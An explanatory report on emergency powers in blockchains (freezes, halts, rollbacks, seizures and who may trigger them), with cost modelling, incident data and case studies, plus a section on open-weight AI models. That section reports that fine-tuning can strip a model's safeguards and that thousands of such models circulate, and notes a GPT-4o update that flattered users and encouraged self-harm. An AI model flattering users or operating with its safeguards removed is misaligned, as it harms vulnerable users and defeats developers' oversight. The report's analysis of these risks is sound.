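# Emergency intervention powers in decentralized systems, and what they imply for open-weight AI

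## How blockchains, exploits and open-weight models work

An emergency intervention is an action outside a system's ordinary operation, taken to stop or undo harm that is under way or imminent. Whether a system allows one is hard to predict from its reputation for openness. After thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance in October 2026, Binance and its partners froze roughly $3 billion of it, according to Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and reposted it on other pages, and nobody could retrieve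 the copies.

The freeze is the stranger of the two events because people often describe cryptocurrency as money that nobody controls. Knowing who does what when money moves helps explain how a freeze can happen in such a system.

### A shared record

A blockchain is a record of who owns what, with identical copies on many computers. New entries go in by the batch. Each batch, or block, carries a short digital fingerprint of the block before it, so anyone who altered an old entry would also change every later fingerprint, and the altered copy would no longer match the others. The computers that store the record and pass on new entries are called nodes. A validator is an operator whose computer also helps decide which transactions enter the record. (On Bitcoin, the oldest blockchain, "miners" do this job by racing to solve a computing puzzle.)

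Each validator on Ethereum locks up at least 32 ether, the network's currency, as a stake. Every twelve seconds the software picks one validator at random to propose the next block, and a committee of other validators votes on whether that block is valid. Thirty-two of these twelve-second slots make an epoch, which lasts a little over six minutes, and every active validator votes once per epoch. The first block of an epoch is a checkpoint. When validators with at least two-thirds of all the stake vote for the same link between two successive checkpoints, the later one is provisionally accepted and the earlier one becomes final.

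The two-thirds figure comes from arithmetic. Any two groups that each hold two-thirds of the stake must overlap by at least one-third (2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3). To make two conflicting histories final, validators with at least a third of all the stake would therefore have to vote for both, and Ethereum's rules destroy the deposits of validators who do that. Ethereum's documentation page *Proof-of-stake (PoS)* thus defines a final block as one that nobody can change without the loss of a large amount of ether. That cost applies as long as validators keep running the same software, but they can agree to install software with different rules.

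### Keys, programs and exploits

An account on a blockchain has a public address and a private key, which is a secret number. Whoever has the key can sign transactions from the account. Validators check the signature but cannot tell who made it. Customers of an exchange such as Binance usually have no key, because the exchange keeps the coins in its own accounts and owes each customer a balance, much as a bank does.

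One key is easy to lose or steal, so organizations often use a multi-signature wallet, an account that moves funds only when a set number of keyholders sign, such as three out of five. The usual shorthand is "m-of-n". Many projects also use these wallets to hold administrative powers over their software, which means a small group of keyholders controls the project.

The software in question consists mostly of smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that can hold coins. Every node runs a contract in the same way whenever someone sends it a transaction. A lending contract, for instance, accepts one kind of coin as collateral and pays out another without a loan officer. Some contracts can't be changed after they are published, while others include a function that lets an administrator pause or replace them. To find out which kind a contract is, a user has to read the code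 or trust someone who has.

Stablecoins and bridges are two uses of smart contracts that matter for this report. A stablecoin is a token meant to keep the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. In the main type, a company called the issuer takes in dollars, creates tokens against them and promises to buy the tokens back, as Tether does with USDT and Circle with USDC. These issuers generally write a power to block any address into the contract. A bridge lets people use a coin from one blockchain on another. Because coins cannot move between two separate records, the bridge locks the original coins in a contract on the first chain and creates matching tokens on the second. All the locked coins sit in one place, and their safety depends on the bridge's check that a deposit or withdrawal on the other chain happened.

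That makes bridges attractive targets for an exploit, meaning the use of a flaw in software or access controls to take funds or gain powers the designers did not intend. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) lists the October 2022 attack on BNB Chain's bridge at $570 million. It puts the total for technical exploits in the decade to 2026 that intervention on the blockchain might have limited at roughly $10 billion. An attacker may find a mistake in a contract, or may steal the keys and sign ordinary transactions with them. Either way, validators see a valid transaction, because the rules for checking a signature or running a contract don't test for theft. Stopping the thief therefore requires stepping outside those rules or using a special power written into them beforehand.

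### One transfer, from signature to settlement

Suppose Ana wants to send 1,000 USDT to Ben on Ethereum, and she has her own key and signs alone. If her tokens were at an exchange, the exchange could refuse to send them. If they were in a multi-signature wallet, her co-signers could refuse to sign.

Ana's wallet app passes the signed message to a node, very often one owned by a company. If the company declines to forward it, Ana can switch to another node or run her own. The message then waits for someone to put it in a block. Most validators accept ready-made blocks from specialist builders, who bid for the slot through go-betweens called relays. The builder can leave Ana's transfer out, the relay can reject a block that contains it, and the validator whose turn it is can ignore it too. (An upgrade called Glamsterdam would move this auction into Ethereum's own rules and remove the need for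 relays, but it was still on test networks in early December 2026 (Ethereum Foundation, 2026).) Any one of these refusals only delays the transfer, because another validator gets a turn twelve seconds later. The transfer needs just one willing validator, which can build the block itself or accept one from a willing builder. To keep the transfer out permanently, practically all validators would have to keep refusing it.

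Once the transfer is in a block, the nodes run the USDT contract, which checks Ana's address against a list of blocked addresses controlled by Tether, the issuer of USDT. If she is on the list, the transfer fails, and it will fail in every later block too, no matter how many validators want to help her. Ether has no such list. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) notes that "Bitcoin and ether have no issuer to call".

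Settlement is the last step on the chain. Validators vote on the block, which usually becomes final within about 15 minutes. Validators with more than a third of the stake could delay this by withholding their votes, but they would delay everyone's transfers along with Ana's.

Ben now has the tokens, but other people may refuse to take them. An exchange can reject his deposit. A lending platform can block him or block everyone. *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance* (White, 2026) describes how the lending project Aave paused some of its markets so that the thief could not borrow against stolen coins. Such measures make the tokens harder to use without changing the record.

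A transfer on a decentralized blockchain passes through perhaps eight parties who could refuse it. Most of them can only delay it, but the token's issuer can stop it completely, as can an exchange that holds the customer's key.

### Three meanings of "decentralized"

People use "decentralized" for at least three properties, and arguments about emergency powers become confused when the speakers mean different ones.

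In its weakest sense, decentralization means that many machines hold copies of the record, so no single failure destroys it. A stronger sense requires that the machines belong to independent owners who do not take orders from one another. *SoK: Uncentralisable Ledgers* (2018), a survey of such systems, distinguishes the two by using "political centralisation" for cases where one authority makes the decisions, however widely the hardware is spread. It borrows a definition under which a decentralized system needs several authorities in charge of different parts, and no authority that all the others fully trust. The most demanding sense requires that no one can override the rules. A node operator interviewed for *Decentralization* (2025) described this property, saying that "there is no one entity that can control the state of information" on the blockchain.

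Any number of computers can hold a copy of the record of Linea, a network built on top of Ethereum, but new transactions go through a sequencer, the program that puts them in order. In January 2026, Linea gave the sequencer a filter to block exploits before they happen. The filter simulates each transaction in advance and drops any that would break a safety rule registered by an application on the network. Elem and Talmon classify it as a power over the whole network, held by whoever operates the sequencer. Adding more copies of the record would not change who holds that power.

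Ana's transfer shows two of the properties without the third. Ethereum has many machines and many independent validators, but one company can still freeze her USDT. Tether controls only its own token, and no one commands Ethereum itself, so the question of who has control must be asked separately for each layer of a system. *SoK: A Stratified Approach to Blockchain Decentralization* (2022) takes this approach, and notes that critics of blockchains find power concentrated in maintenance, upgrades and wealth, none of which a count of machines would reveal.

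Strictly speaking, the rules of any blockchain can be overridden. The rules are software, and *Techno-Utopians, Scammers, and Bullshitters* (2023), an interview study of people who run and finance blockchain projects, notes that governing bodies and core developers often update them, sometimes under pressure from regulators. The new rules take effect if enough validators and users install the new version. Chains differ in how many people have to agree and whether anyone outside that group would hear of the change in time to object.

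### Models as files

A language model produces text by doing arithmetic with a very large set of numbers, called its weights or parameters. During training, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The trained weights are saved as a file. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of 60.8 gibibytes, and it runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training it took 2.1 million processor-hours, or about 240 years on one processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Copying the file over a 100-megabit home connection takes about an hour and a half.

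The provider of a hosted model keeps the model file on its own servers. Users send text to those servers and get an answer back, so the provider can filter requests, close an account, or quietly swap the model for another. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o. After OpenAI updated it in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI had no such remedy for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. When OpenAI released that model, it warned that it would be unable to add safeguards later or revoke access.

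Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, mostly for ordinary purposes such as teaching it a firm's house style or improving its grasp of a language it handles badly. Developers also use training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can weaken or remove those refusals. Filters that sit outside the model are even easier to remove, because someone running a private copy can leave them off. Casper and colleagues conclude that someone with enough data and effort can undo any model's safeguards, and that protective techniques can at most increase the data and effort required. One reason may be that fine-tuning tends to change a model only superficially. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues, who described fine-tuning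 as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. In July 2026, the download site Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models whose labels advertised that their safeguards had been removed, according to a count in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

A widely copied model is in one respect more decentralized than any blockchain, because each copy works independently of the others. The copies of a blockchain have to be kept consistent, which gives a majority, a developer team or an issuer a way to intervene. A person with the model file on a disconnected computer can keep using it whatever the developer, or every other user, decides.

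Two questions apply to both kinds of system. The factual question is who can intervene when something goes wrong, by what means, and how much else they would stop in the process. The other question is which of those people have the right to intervene, and who gave it to them. Tether's power to freeze a token answers the first question for that token, but not the second.

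## Kinds of emergency intervention and what each costs

Elem and Talmon classify emergency interventions by scope, meaning how much of a system they affect, and by authority, meaning who can trigger them. Scope has five levels.

| Scope | What the intervention affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Every transaction on a blockchain | Validators halted BNB Chain in October 2022 |
| Asset | One token, wherever people use it | The board of a bridge to Gnosis Chain stopped withdrawals of several major tokens in November 2025 |
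| Protocol | One application | The team behind Cork Protocol paused its remaining markets about an hour after an alert in May 2025 |
| Module | One part of an application | The exchange dYdX tightened trading limits in a single market in November 2023 |
| Account | Particular addresses | Flow restricted 1,060 accounts, under 0.01% of its total, after an attack in December 2025 |

Some levels overlap. Tether's power to block addresses appears under both "asset" and "account" because Tether controls the whole token but usually blocks one holder at a time. The levels also aren't strictly ordered from largest to smallest, since a freeze on a popular stablecoin could affect more people than a halt of a minor blockchain.

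### Keyholders, committees and votes

Elem and Talmon distinguish three kinds of authority. One is the signer set, a small group, usually the project's own team, whose members hold the keys and can act immediately. In March 2024 the lending project Liqwid gave its core team a "kill switch" that needs only one signature and can stop its markets within 5 to 15 minutes if price data fail.

A delegated body is a committee that acts under a mandate from a wider community. StakeWise, a project that issues tokens representing staked ether, has a committee of seven, and its core team holds only one seat. After an attack in November 2025, the committee destroyed stolen tokens in the thief's wallet and issued replacements to an address the project controlled, recovering $20.7 million. The team then started a vote to give up this power.

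A governance process is a vote, usually weighted by how many tokens each voter holds. In September 2021, an upgrade to the lending project Compound began handing out tokens by mistake. The repair had to go through the same slow voting process that had approved the upgrade, according to *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026).

Signer sets and delegated bodies often use the same tool, a multi-signature wallet, so the code alone does not show which one a project has. They differ in whether the keyholders answer to anyone who can limit or replace them.

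Votes are often less broad than they sound. Madhwal and colleagues studied decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), projects whose token holders vote on decisions and can lend their votes to delegates. Across the 52 projects with suitable data, the largest delegate held a median of about 42% of all delegated votes, and the ten largest held a median of about 98%. In almost two-thirds of the 38 projects where quorum could be analyzed, the largest delegate could alone reach it, meaning the minimum turnout for a valid vote. That delegate might still lose the vote, and large delegates may disagree with one another. But a project can accept the delay of a vote and still not get a broad decision.

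### A formula for the cost

The choice among these arrangements is a trade-off, which Elem and Talmon write as a formula:

**Expected cost = standing cost + the sum, over all possible events, of probability × (containment time × damage rate + collateral cost)**

The standing cost is what a project loses by having the power, even if nobody uses it. Some people will not trust their money to a system that a few keyholders can override, and the project's token may be worth less as a result. The other costs arise only when something goes wrong. One is the amount stolen before the intervention takes effect, which equals the containment time multiplied by the damage rate. Another is the collateral cost, the harm the intervention does to everyone else, such as users who cannot withdraw during a pause.

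Suppose an attacker can drain $1 million a minute from a pool of $200 million. The project could give a few keyholders the power to pause withdrawals, or it could require a vote. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Keyholders | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | 30 minutes | 3 days |
| Amount stolen in an attack | $30m | $200m |
| Collateral cost | $1m | $1m |
| Standing cost per year | $3m | $0.2m |
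| Expected cost if the yearly chance of attack is 5% | 3 + 0.05 × 31 = **$4.55m** | 0.2 + 0.05 × 201 = **$10.25m** |
| Expected cost if the yearly chance of attack is 1% | 3 + 0.01 × 31 = **$3.31m** | 0.2 + 0.01 × 201 = **$2.21m** |

Keyholders cost less than a vote if the annual chance of an attack is above about 1.65%, or one attack every 61 years, so they are the cheaper choice at 5%. Below that rate, for example at 1%, the project would lose more money from reduced trust than it would save by preventing thefts.

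The table caps the loss at the $200 million in the pool, but the formula does not. Three days contain 4,320 minutes, so the uncapped formula gives a loss of $4.32 billion. The vote would then cost $43.41 million a year even at a 1% chance of attack, and the keyholders would look better at any rate above roughly one attack in 1,500 years. With the cap, the loss stops growing after three hours and twenty minutes, when the pool is empty, so a vote that takes a day contains the theft no better than one that takes a month.

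The formula also leaves out how long a pause lasts. Elem and Talmon count collateral cost once per incident. They argue that multiplying it by containment time would make a three-day vote appear 144 times more disruptive than a 30-minute response, although users would experience the same pause. That is a good reason to ignore the time before a pause starts, but not the time until it ends. If the keyholders' pause cost users $1 million an hour and lasted a week, the expected cost of the keyholder option at a 5% chance of attack would rise to $12.9 million, more than the vote. Elem and Talmon estimate collateral cost by dividing a day's trading volume by the 1,440 minutes in a day, which gives a figure for one minute of disruption, so someone still has to decide how many minutes to count.

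Two further assumptions favor keyholders, the first being that they will act. In a talk on the paper, Elem and Talmon point out that anyone who triggers an intervention leaves a signature on the record, so doing nothing and pleading uncertainty may be safer for their career. If the keyholders in the example did nothing in half of attacks, their expected cost at a 5% chance of attack would rise from $4.55 million to $8.78 million.

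The example also assumes that the chance of an attack is the same whoever holds the power, but keys can attract thieves. In October 2024 attackers got into the hardware wallets of people who held keys to the lending project Radiant Capital and took about $50 million. If the keys in the example added a 1% yearly chance that a thief would use them to empty the pool, the keyholder option would cost another $2 million a year. A key that can only pause withdrawals carries much less of this risk, because a thief could use it to stop the pool but not to take the money. The scope of a power therefore affects the risk of having it as well as the disruption from using it.

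### What the incident data show

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to early 2026, with total losses of $78.81 billion. Emergency powers could not have reduced most of these losses. Ten collapses, including those of the exchange FTX and the stablecoin project Terra, account for $61.80 billion. Another 94 cases were mostly frauds, phishing and similar losses that nobody could have stopped on the blockchain. Intervention was possible in the remaining 601 incidents, all exploits, which caused $9.60 billion in losses.

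Somebody intervened in 130 of the 601 cases. These were mostly the bigger ones, accounting for $7.51 billion of the $9.60 billion at stake, and the interventions saved about $2.51 billion. Elem and Talmon based their comparison on the 52 interventions whose timing, authority, scope and outcome they could verify.

| Authority | Verified cases | Median time to contain | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
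| Signer set | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Delegated body | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Governance process | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The order of the times is plausible, since three people can sign a transaction faster than thousands can vote. The times themselves are rough, and the project's website, Legitimate Intervention Framework, acknowledges that many are estimated from block and proposal timestamps. They are also measured from the first credible alert, so they exclude any delay in detecting the theft. Nobody noticed the $625 million theft from the Ronin bridge in March 2022 for six days, and no choice of authority would have made up for that delay.

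The success rates must be averages of the share of threatened money each intervention saved, because five cases cannot produce a rate of 87.8% if each one either succeeded or failed. According to the chart notes on Legitimate Intervention Framework, most interventions saved either more than 80% or less than 20%. The 38% for signer sets therefore seems to combine near-complete rescues with near-complete failures, and doesn't describe a typical case.

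Governance votes are the slowest method in the table and appear to work best, but the five governance cases are mostly recoveries, in which voters decided what to do with money that was no longer moving. On Sui, for example, validators had already frozen $162 million before the vote to return it, and a vote on Gnosis Chain also recovered funds that were already frozen. These recoveries depended on someone else having acted quickly. Signer sets, by contrast, mostly had to stop thefts in progress.

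With so few cases, classifying one differently can change the result. The website's charts still show an earlier count of six governance cases, with an average success rate of 73.2%. Dropping one case that saved nothing would raise that average to 87.8%, which matches the later figure.

The cost formula leaves out the value of recovering stolen money. If the vote in the worked example later recovered 60% of the stolen money, its expected cost at a 5% chance of attack would fall from $10.25 million to $4.25 million, slightly below the cost of the keyholders. But someone would have to stop the thief from moving the money while the voters decided. It therefore makes more sense to combine keyholders and votes than to choose between them, and Elem and Talmon recommend doing so.

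They also describe delegated bodies as the "sweet spot" between speed and trust. That may be right, but it rests on only nine cases. In the full set of 130 interventions, by the website's account, signer sets had a success rate of 67.6%, well above the 54.4% for delegated bodies in the verified cases. Authority was also not assigned at random, and projects with an elected security council may also have better monitoring, more money for audits and simpler code. The website itself acknowledges that successful interventions are more likely to leave a public record than failed ones. Madhwal and colleagues discuss three incidents in detail but decline to estimate how well any kind of emergency power works, because nobody has assembled a complete list of failures.

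The evidence that speed matters has a different problem, which is that the sources describe the same two figures differently. The project's home page, Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Legitimate Overrides*, gives them as the average share of losses prevented, 82.5% for interventions within 60 minutes and 10.9% for those after 24 hours. Elem's forum post *Legitimate Overrides* (2026) gives them as the success rates for 2025 and 2024. The website's chart notes use them for both comparisons. Both pairs of averages are unlikely to match to the decimal by coincidence, so at least one description is probably wrong. Even without the figures, we can expect speed to matter because a thief who has more time can take more.

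### Narrow powers and public approval

Elem and Talmon predicted that narrow interventions would contain attacks about as well as broad ones while disturbing fewer people. The prediction about containment has some support, since interventions at the account and module levels did no worse than those at the protocol and network levels and were slightly faster at the median. However, Elem and Talmon did not measure disruption. They used breadth of scope as a stand-in for it, which assumes that narrower interventions disturb fewer people.

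There are too few cases for finer comparisons. Five levels of scope and three kinds of authority make fifteen combinations, so the 52 cases average about 3.5 per combination. The website's home page lists a 92% success rate for account-level action by a delegated body, but its chart notes list 78%.

Narrow powers can also fail to stop an attacker. During the November 2025 attack on Balancer, an exchange whose software ran on several blockchains, the operators of the Sonic blockchain froze the suspected attacker's accounts within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the attacker signed permissions that let an unfrozen address move the tokens. About 78.5% of the funds were lost.

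A further prediction was that public approval would lower the standing cost of an emergency power. To test it, Elem and Talmon ran 271 posts through a program that scores the tone of the words from −1 to +1. The average was +0.028, or almost exactly neutral. They then calculated the standing cost as:

**Standing cost = the project's market value × a discount rate × (1 − average sentiment)**

They presented this as confirmation of the prediction, but the reasoning is circular. The formula subtracts sentiment, so cost falls as sentiment rises, whatever the posts contain. A real test would need a separate measure of cost, such as the change in a token's price after a project adopts an emergency power or, like StakeWise, moves to give one up.

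The posts are also a weak measure of approval. Of the 271 posts, 148 came from general Twitter discussions about hacks, pauses and recoveries rather than from debates about a particular intervention. A program that rates posts by their words may give a low score to one that mentions "theft" and "attack", even if its writer welcomed the freeze.

The discount rate is a larger unknown in that formula than sentiment. At a rate of 1%, a project worth $300 million would have the $3 million standing cost of the worked example. At 0.1%, the cost would be $300,000, and the keyholders would be cheaper than the vote even at a 1% chance of attack. Nobody has established what the rate should be, and Elem asks readers for suggestions in the forum post. A project using the formula also has to convert a one-time drop in market value into a yearly cost before adding it to a yearly risk of attack.

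### Designing for the largest thefts

The firmest finding is that a few incidents account for most of the losses. Of the 601 exploits in which intervention was possible, fewer than 50 make up around 80% of the total loss. The median loss was $2.4 million and the mean was about $16 million. The October 2026 theft from Binance was about two-thirds as large as all 601 combined.

Elem and Talmon describe this pattern as a power law with an exponent of about 1.33. In a power law, the probability of a loss falls as a fixed power of its size, so very large losses are far more likely than under a bell curve. In their talk, they conclude that the distribution has a finite mean but infinite variance, which would make the usual methods of estimating risk unreliable.

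Their conclusion may be too optimistic, because it holds only if 1.33 describes how quickly the chance of *exceeding* a given loss declines. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), the standard guide to fitting such curves, instead applies the exponent to the probability density, p(x) ∝ x^−α. If 1.33 is that exponent, the mean loss is infinite as well, as it is for any power law with an exponent of 2 or less under that definition.

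The project's home page gives the exponent as 1.33 ± 0.01, which is probably a density exponent, judging by the margin of error. For 601 cases, the standard error would be (α − 1)/√n, or about 0.013, under the density definition and about 0.054 under the other. A density exponent of 1.33 implies an infinite mean, so the cost formula would give an infinite expected cost for every arrangement and could not rank them. No thief can take more than a system holds, which is another reason to put a cap in the formula.

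The power law may not fit. Elem and Talmon report a p-value below 0.001 as confirmation that it does. But in the test that Clauset and colleagues recommend, a low p-value is evidence against the power law, which they reject unless the value is above 0.1. The observed concentration of losses does not depend on the fit, because it comes from simple counting.

Because of that concentration, the typical incident is a poor guide for designers. If the pool and the rate of theft in the worked example were ten times larger and the standing costs stayed the same, using keyholders would cost $6.01 million at a 1% chance of attack, and using a vote would cost $20.21 million. At the same chance of attack, the vote was cheaper for the smaller pool. A power that works well against forty small thefts but fails against one very large theft may save little money overall. A long record without a disaster is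 also weak evidence, because the most important event may happen once in a decade.

Designers can also reduce the cost of the power itself. Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Strategic Framework* proposes an "optimistic freeze", a narrow pause that a small group can trigger immediately and that expires unless a wider vote confirms it. If these limits cut the keyholders' standing cost in the worked example from $3 million to $1 million, their total cost would be $1.31 million at a 1% chance of attack, making them cheaper than the vote even at that probability. The website projects that such freezes in the 100 largest applications would have saved a further $2.8 billion to $4.3 billion. This estimate comes from the cost model and has the same problems.

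Madhwal and colleagues also consider what conditions must hold before anyone can use the power, whether its effects are reversible, and whether token holders can review the decision and replace the people who made it. Classifying powers by scope and authority alone would group an unlimited power to pause with one that lapses after a day.

An expiry date on a pause is different from an expiry date on the power to pause, which can leave a team unable to stop an attack. Balancer's team could pause each pool only during a fixed period after its launch, so that the pools would eventually run without anyone in control. When Balancer was attacked, that period had ended for one version of the affected pools, and the team could not stop the attacker from draining them. A newer version was still within its period, and the team paused those pools and contained the loss. Because the pools were closely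 related and faced the same attack, this comparison is better evidence for the value of a pause than any of the success rates. Elem and Talmon recommend ending such powers only after a project has passed specific security tests, such as a long period in which paid bug hunters find no critical flaw.

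## Freezing accounts and halting chains

Balancer's team could pause its newer pools because their contracts contained a pause switch. In many thefts nobody has such a switch, or the thief has already moved the coins into an ordinary account that the project's contracts can't control. The validators may then be the only people who can stop the money from moving. They can refuse to process transactions from one account or stop processing transactions altogether.

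### How validators block an account or stop a chain

A freeze starts when someone traces stolen coins to an account and tells the validators' operators. Each operator adds the account to a list that the validator software checks, and the software then rejects the account's transactions. The thief still has the key, and the coins still appear under the thief's address, but the thief can't move them.

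The list can be built into the software or kept as a setting. Elem and Talmon give BNB Chain as an example of a built-in list, which operators can change only by installing a new version, and Sui as an example of one they can edit while the network runs. An editable list is faster to use in an emergency, but it is also easier to use without much discussion.

The number of validators needed to freeze an account depends on how strictly they enforce the freeze. If they only leave the thief's transactions out of the blocks they build, a single validator outside the agreement can include one, as with Ana's transfer on Ethereum. They can also vote against any block that contains such a transaction. On chains where a block needs approval from two-thirds of the voting weight before it enters the record, validators with a little over a third can keep the account frozen this way for as long as they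 like.

Validators halt a chain by applying the same veto to every block. The Cosmos Hub and Cronos, two chains that halted in 2026, both use CometBFT, a program that adds one block at a time. One validator proposes a block, the others vote on it in two rounds, and the block counts only if more than two-thirds of the voting weight approves. *postmortem march 2026 consensus halt* (2026) describes a stoppage on another CometBFT network and works with a set of 50 validators. Two-thirds of 50 is 33.3, so 34 must agree. If 17 switch off their machines, only 33 remain, and the chain stops at its last completed block.

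If agreement requires a share *q* of the voting weight, validators with more than 1 − *q* can prevent it. When *q* is two-thirds, they need just over one-third. CometBFT requires *more* than two-thirds, so exactly one-third is enough to block agreement. Raising *q* to 80% would make conflicting histories harder to create, because any two groups of that size share at least 60% of the voting weight. But validators with just over 20% could then stop the chain.

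Voting weight usually follows stake, so a network with many validators may need only a few of them to halt it. For example, if the three largest of 100 validators hold 15%, 11% and 8% of the stake, they hold 34% together and can halt the network without the other 97.

Restarting the chain also takes two-thirds of the votes. A minority can therefore hold money in place, but moving it or rewriting the record takes about twice as many votes. This difference matters for judging the episodes below, because some validators only stopped activity while others also decided where the coins should go.

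Ethereum is harder to stop. Withholding votes delays finality, but the remaining validators keep adding blocks. The software gradually reduces the absent validators' stake until the others hold two-thirds of the total again. Bitcoin has no such vote, and any miner who keeps working can add a block.

A chain can also halt by accident, since 17 crashed machines have the same effect as 17 operators who object. On the network with 50 validators, one part of the software recognized only 45 of them but still needed 34 approvals, so 12 absences among those 45 would have been enough to block agreement in that part.

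### What happens to everyone else

A freeze or halt is often the first step toward a rollback or a seizure. In a rollback, the validators choose the last block to keep, load a saved copy of all accounts as of that block, and build new blocks from there. In a seizure, they take coins out of an account without its key. The ordinary rules would reject such a transfer, so they must either install software that makes an exception or use an existing administrative power.

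| Measure | Effect on the attacker | Effect on uninvolved users |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | The coins stay in the account but cannot move | None, unless the operators list the wrong address |
| Halt | The attacker cannot move anything on that chain | Nobody can pay, trade or repay a loan until the restart |
| Rollback | The account returns to its state before the theft | Every later transaction disappears, whoever made it |
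| Seizure | The coins go to an account that someone else controls | Balances stay the same, but a private key no longer guarantees possession |

A halt can cause financial losses as well as delays. If the price of ether falls on other markets during the halt, someone who has borrowed against it can't add collateral. When the chain restarts, the lending contract can sell the existing collateral at the new price before the borrower's transaction is processed.

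A rollback is worse for anyone who has already acted on a payment. If Ana bought a bicycle from Ben during the canceled period, she gets her money back and still has the bicycle. A rollback can also duplicate tokens sent to another blockchain. If Ben used a bridge to send 1,000 tokens to Ethereum during that period, the bridge has already paid him there, and Ethereum's validators have no reason to undo the payment. The rollback also restores his old balance on the first chain, so he has the tokens twice and the bridge is 1,000 short.

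The same boundary protects a thief who moves the funds off the chain in time, because a chain can rewrite only its own record. Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, adds that Bitcoin and Ethereum resist a deliberate rewind because thousands of independent operators would have to agree to it, not because a mathematical law prevents it.

The later a rollback happens, the more legitimate transactions it cancels. Toon (2026), in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, mentions a June 2026 exploit that created 40 unbacked bitcoin tokens, worth $3.6 million at the time, on a bridge called Nomic. The affected exchange, Osmosis, took 74 days to discover it. A rollback to remove those tokens would also have canceled more than ten weeks of everyone's trades. A freeze still has little effect on other users after 74 days,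 provided the thief hasn't moved the coins.

### Sui and the Cetus theft

On May 22, 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, the largest decentralized exchange on the Sui blockchain. The attacker exploited a flaw in an open-source arithmetic library that Cetus used. A function that should have rejected numbers above a 192-bit limit checked them against a 256-bit limit. The attacker could therefore repeatedly deposit a few tokens, get credit for an enormous deposit, and withdraw other people's money. Four Pillars, a research firm that reviewed the episode while voting on the recovery was still open, stresses that neither Sui nor its programming language was at fault.

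Sui's validators quickly froze about $162 million, using an existing feature of their software for denying transactions. Roughly $61 million remained outside the freeze. Everyone else on Sui could keep trading.

The freeze did not return the money to Cetus's customers, so Cetus proposed a special transaction that would move the coins from the attacker's address to a multi-signature wallet controlled by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and the security company OtterSec. Validators with 90.9% of the stake backed the recovery, far more than the roughly one-third that can block a transaction.

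Some critics objected to the freeze itself. They argued that if validators and a foundation can quickly agree to block a thief, they can do the same to a dissident or a competitor, so Sui can hardly call itself resistant to censorship. Others objected more to the transfer, which they called a "soft rollback" because it changed who owned the coins after the fact. They were right that a group of validators had reassigned property without the holder's key. But the name is a little misleading, because a real rollback does harm mainly by erasing other people's transactions, and this transfer erased none.

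The 90.9% is also only an indirect measure of support among Sui's token holders. Holders delegate their stake to validators, and each validator's vote counted all the stake delegated to it, whatever the holders thought. Four Pillars contrasts this with Cosmos, where a holder who disagrees with a validator can cast a separate vote.

Four Pillars still defended the intervention. It argued that decentralization is a means of protecting people's property, so a chain should not let a thief keep $162 million to preserve it. It also expected businesses to prefer a network that intervenes under published rules to one that never intervenes. Sui, however, had no such rules. Four Pillars asked whether validators should also freeze a $20 theft, and why the whole network should rescue an exchange from the consequences of its own choice of software library. A successful rescue makes these questions harder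 to answer, because the next victim will expect one too.

### The Arbitrum Security Council

Sui's validators had to organize a vote before they could take the coins. On Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, an elected committee called the Security Council already had enough power to seize funds. In April 2026 it seized funds linked to an attack on Kelp, a project that issues the token rsETH in return for ether deposits.

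The attacker had compromised the systems that verified Kelp's messages between blockchains, and obtained about 18% of all rsETH in circulation. The attacker then used the rsETH as collateral on Aave, Compound, Euler and other lending platforms to borrow about $236 million in wrapped ether, according to *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), a review of recent recoveries by the law firm Travers Smith. Wrapped ether is a version of ether that contracts can handle like any other token.

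Those loans made the theft much harder to contain. They left the lenders with the doubtful rsETH and the attacker with ether. Because ether has no issuer who can block it, stopping it required a power over the network itself.

Arbitrum's token holders elect the council's twelve members. Under the network's constitution, nine of them can change its core contracts immediately in an emergency, without a token-holder vote, but must publish an explanation afterward. That power also lets them take coins from any account by installing a version of the contracts that permits the transfer, moving the coins, and then restoring the old version. Other users keep their balances, and the network does not have to stop.

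A seizure can affect uninvolved users less than a halt does, but it is a more troubling power. The council's emergency authority exists mainly to repair Arbitrum, and the fault in this case was in Kelp's systems. If nine people may move coins because of a theft elsewhere, it is hard to see which thefts they could not act on. The council's best defense is that token holders gave it this power before anyone knew who would need it, and can vote members out for misusing it. Sui's validators had no such mandate, although many more people had to agree before the coins moved in Sui's case.

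### BNB Chain stops for a few hours

In October 2022 an attacker exploited BNB Chain's bridge for about $566 million and began moving the proceeds to other blockchains. The chain's operators had neither an elected council nor a list ready for use. According to Blockworks' *What It Takes to Halt a ‘Decentralized’ Blockchain Like Binance*, they contacted the validators "one by one", and 19 of the 26 agreed to stop. About $100 million got away, but the halt kept some $466 million, or 82%, on a chain where the operators could deal with it.

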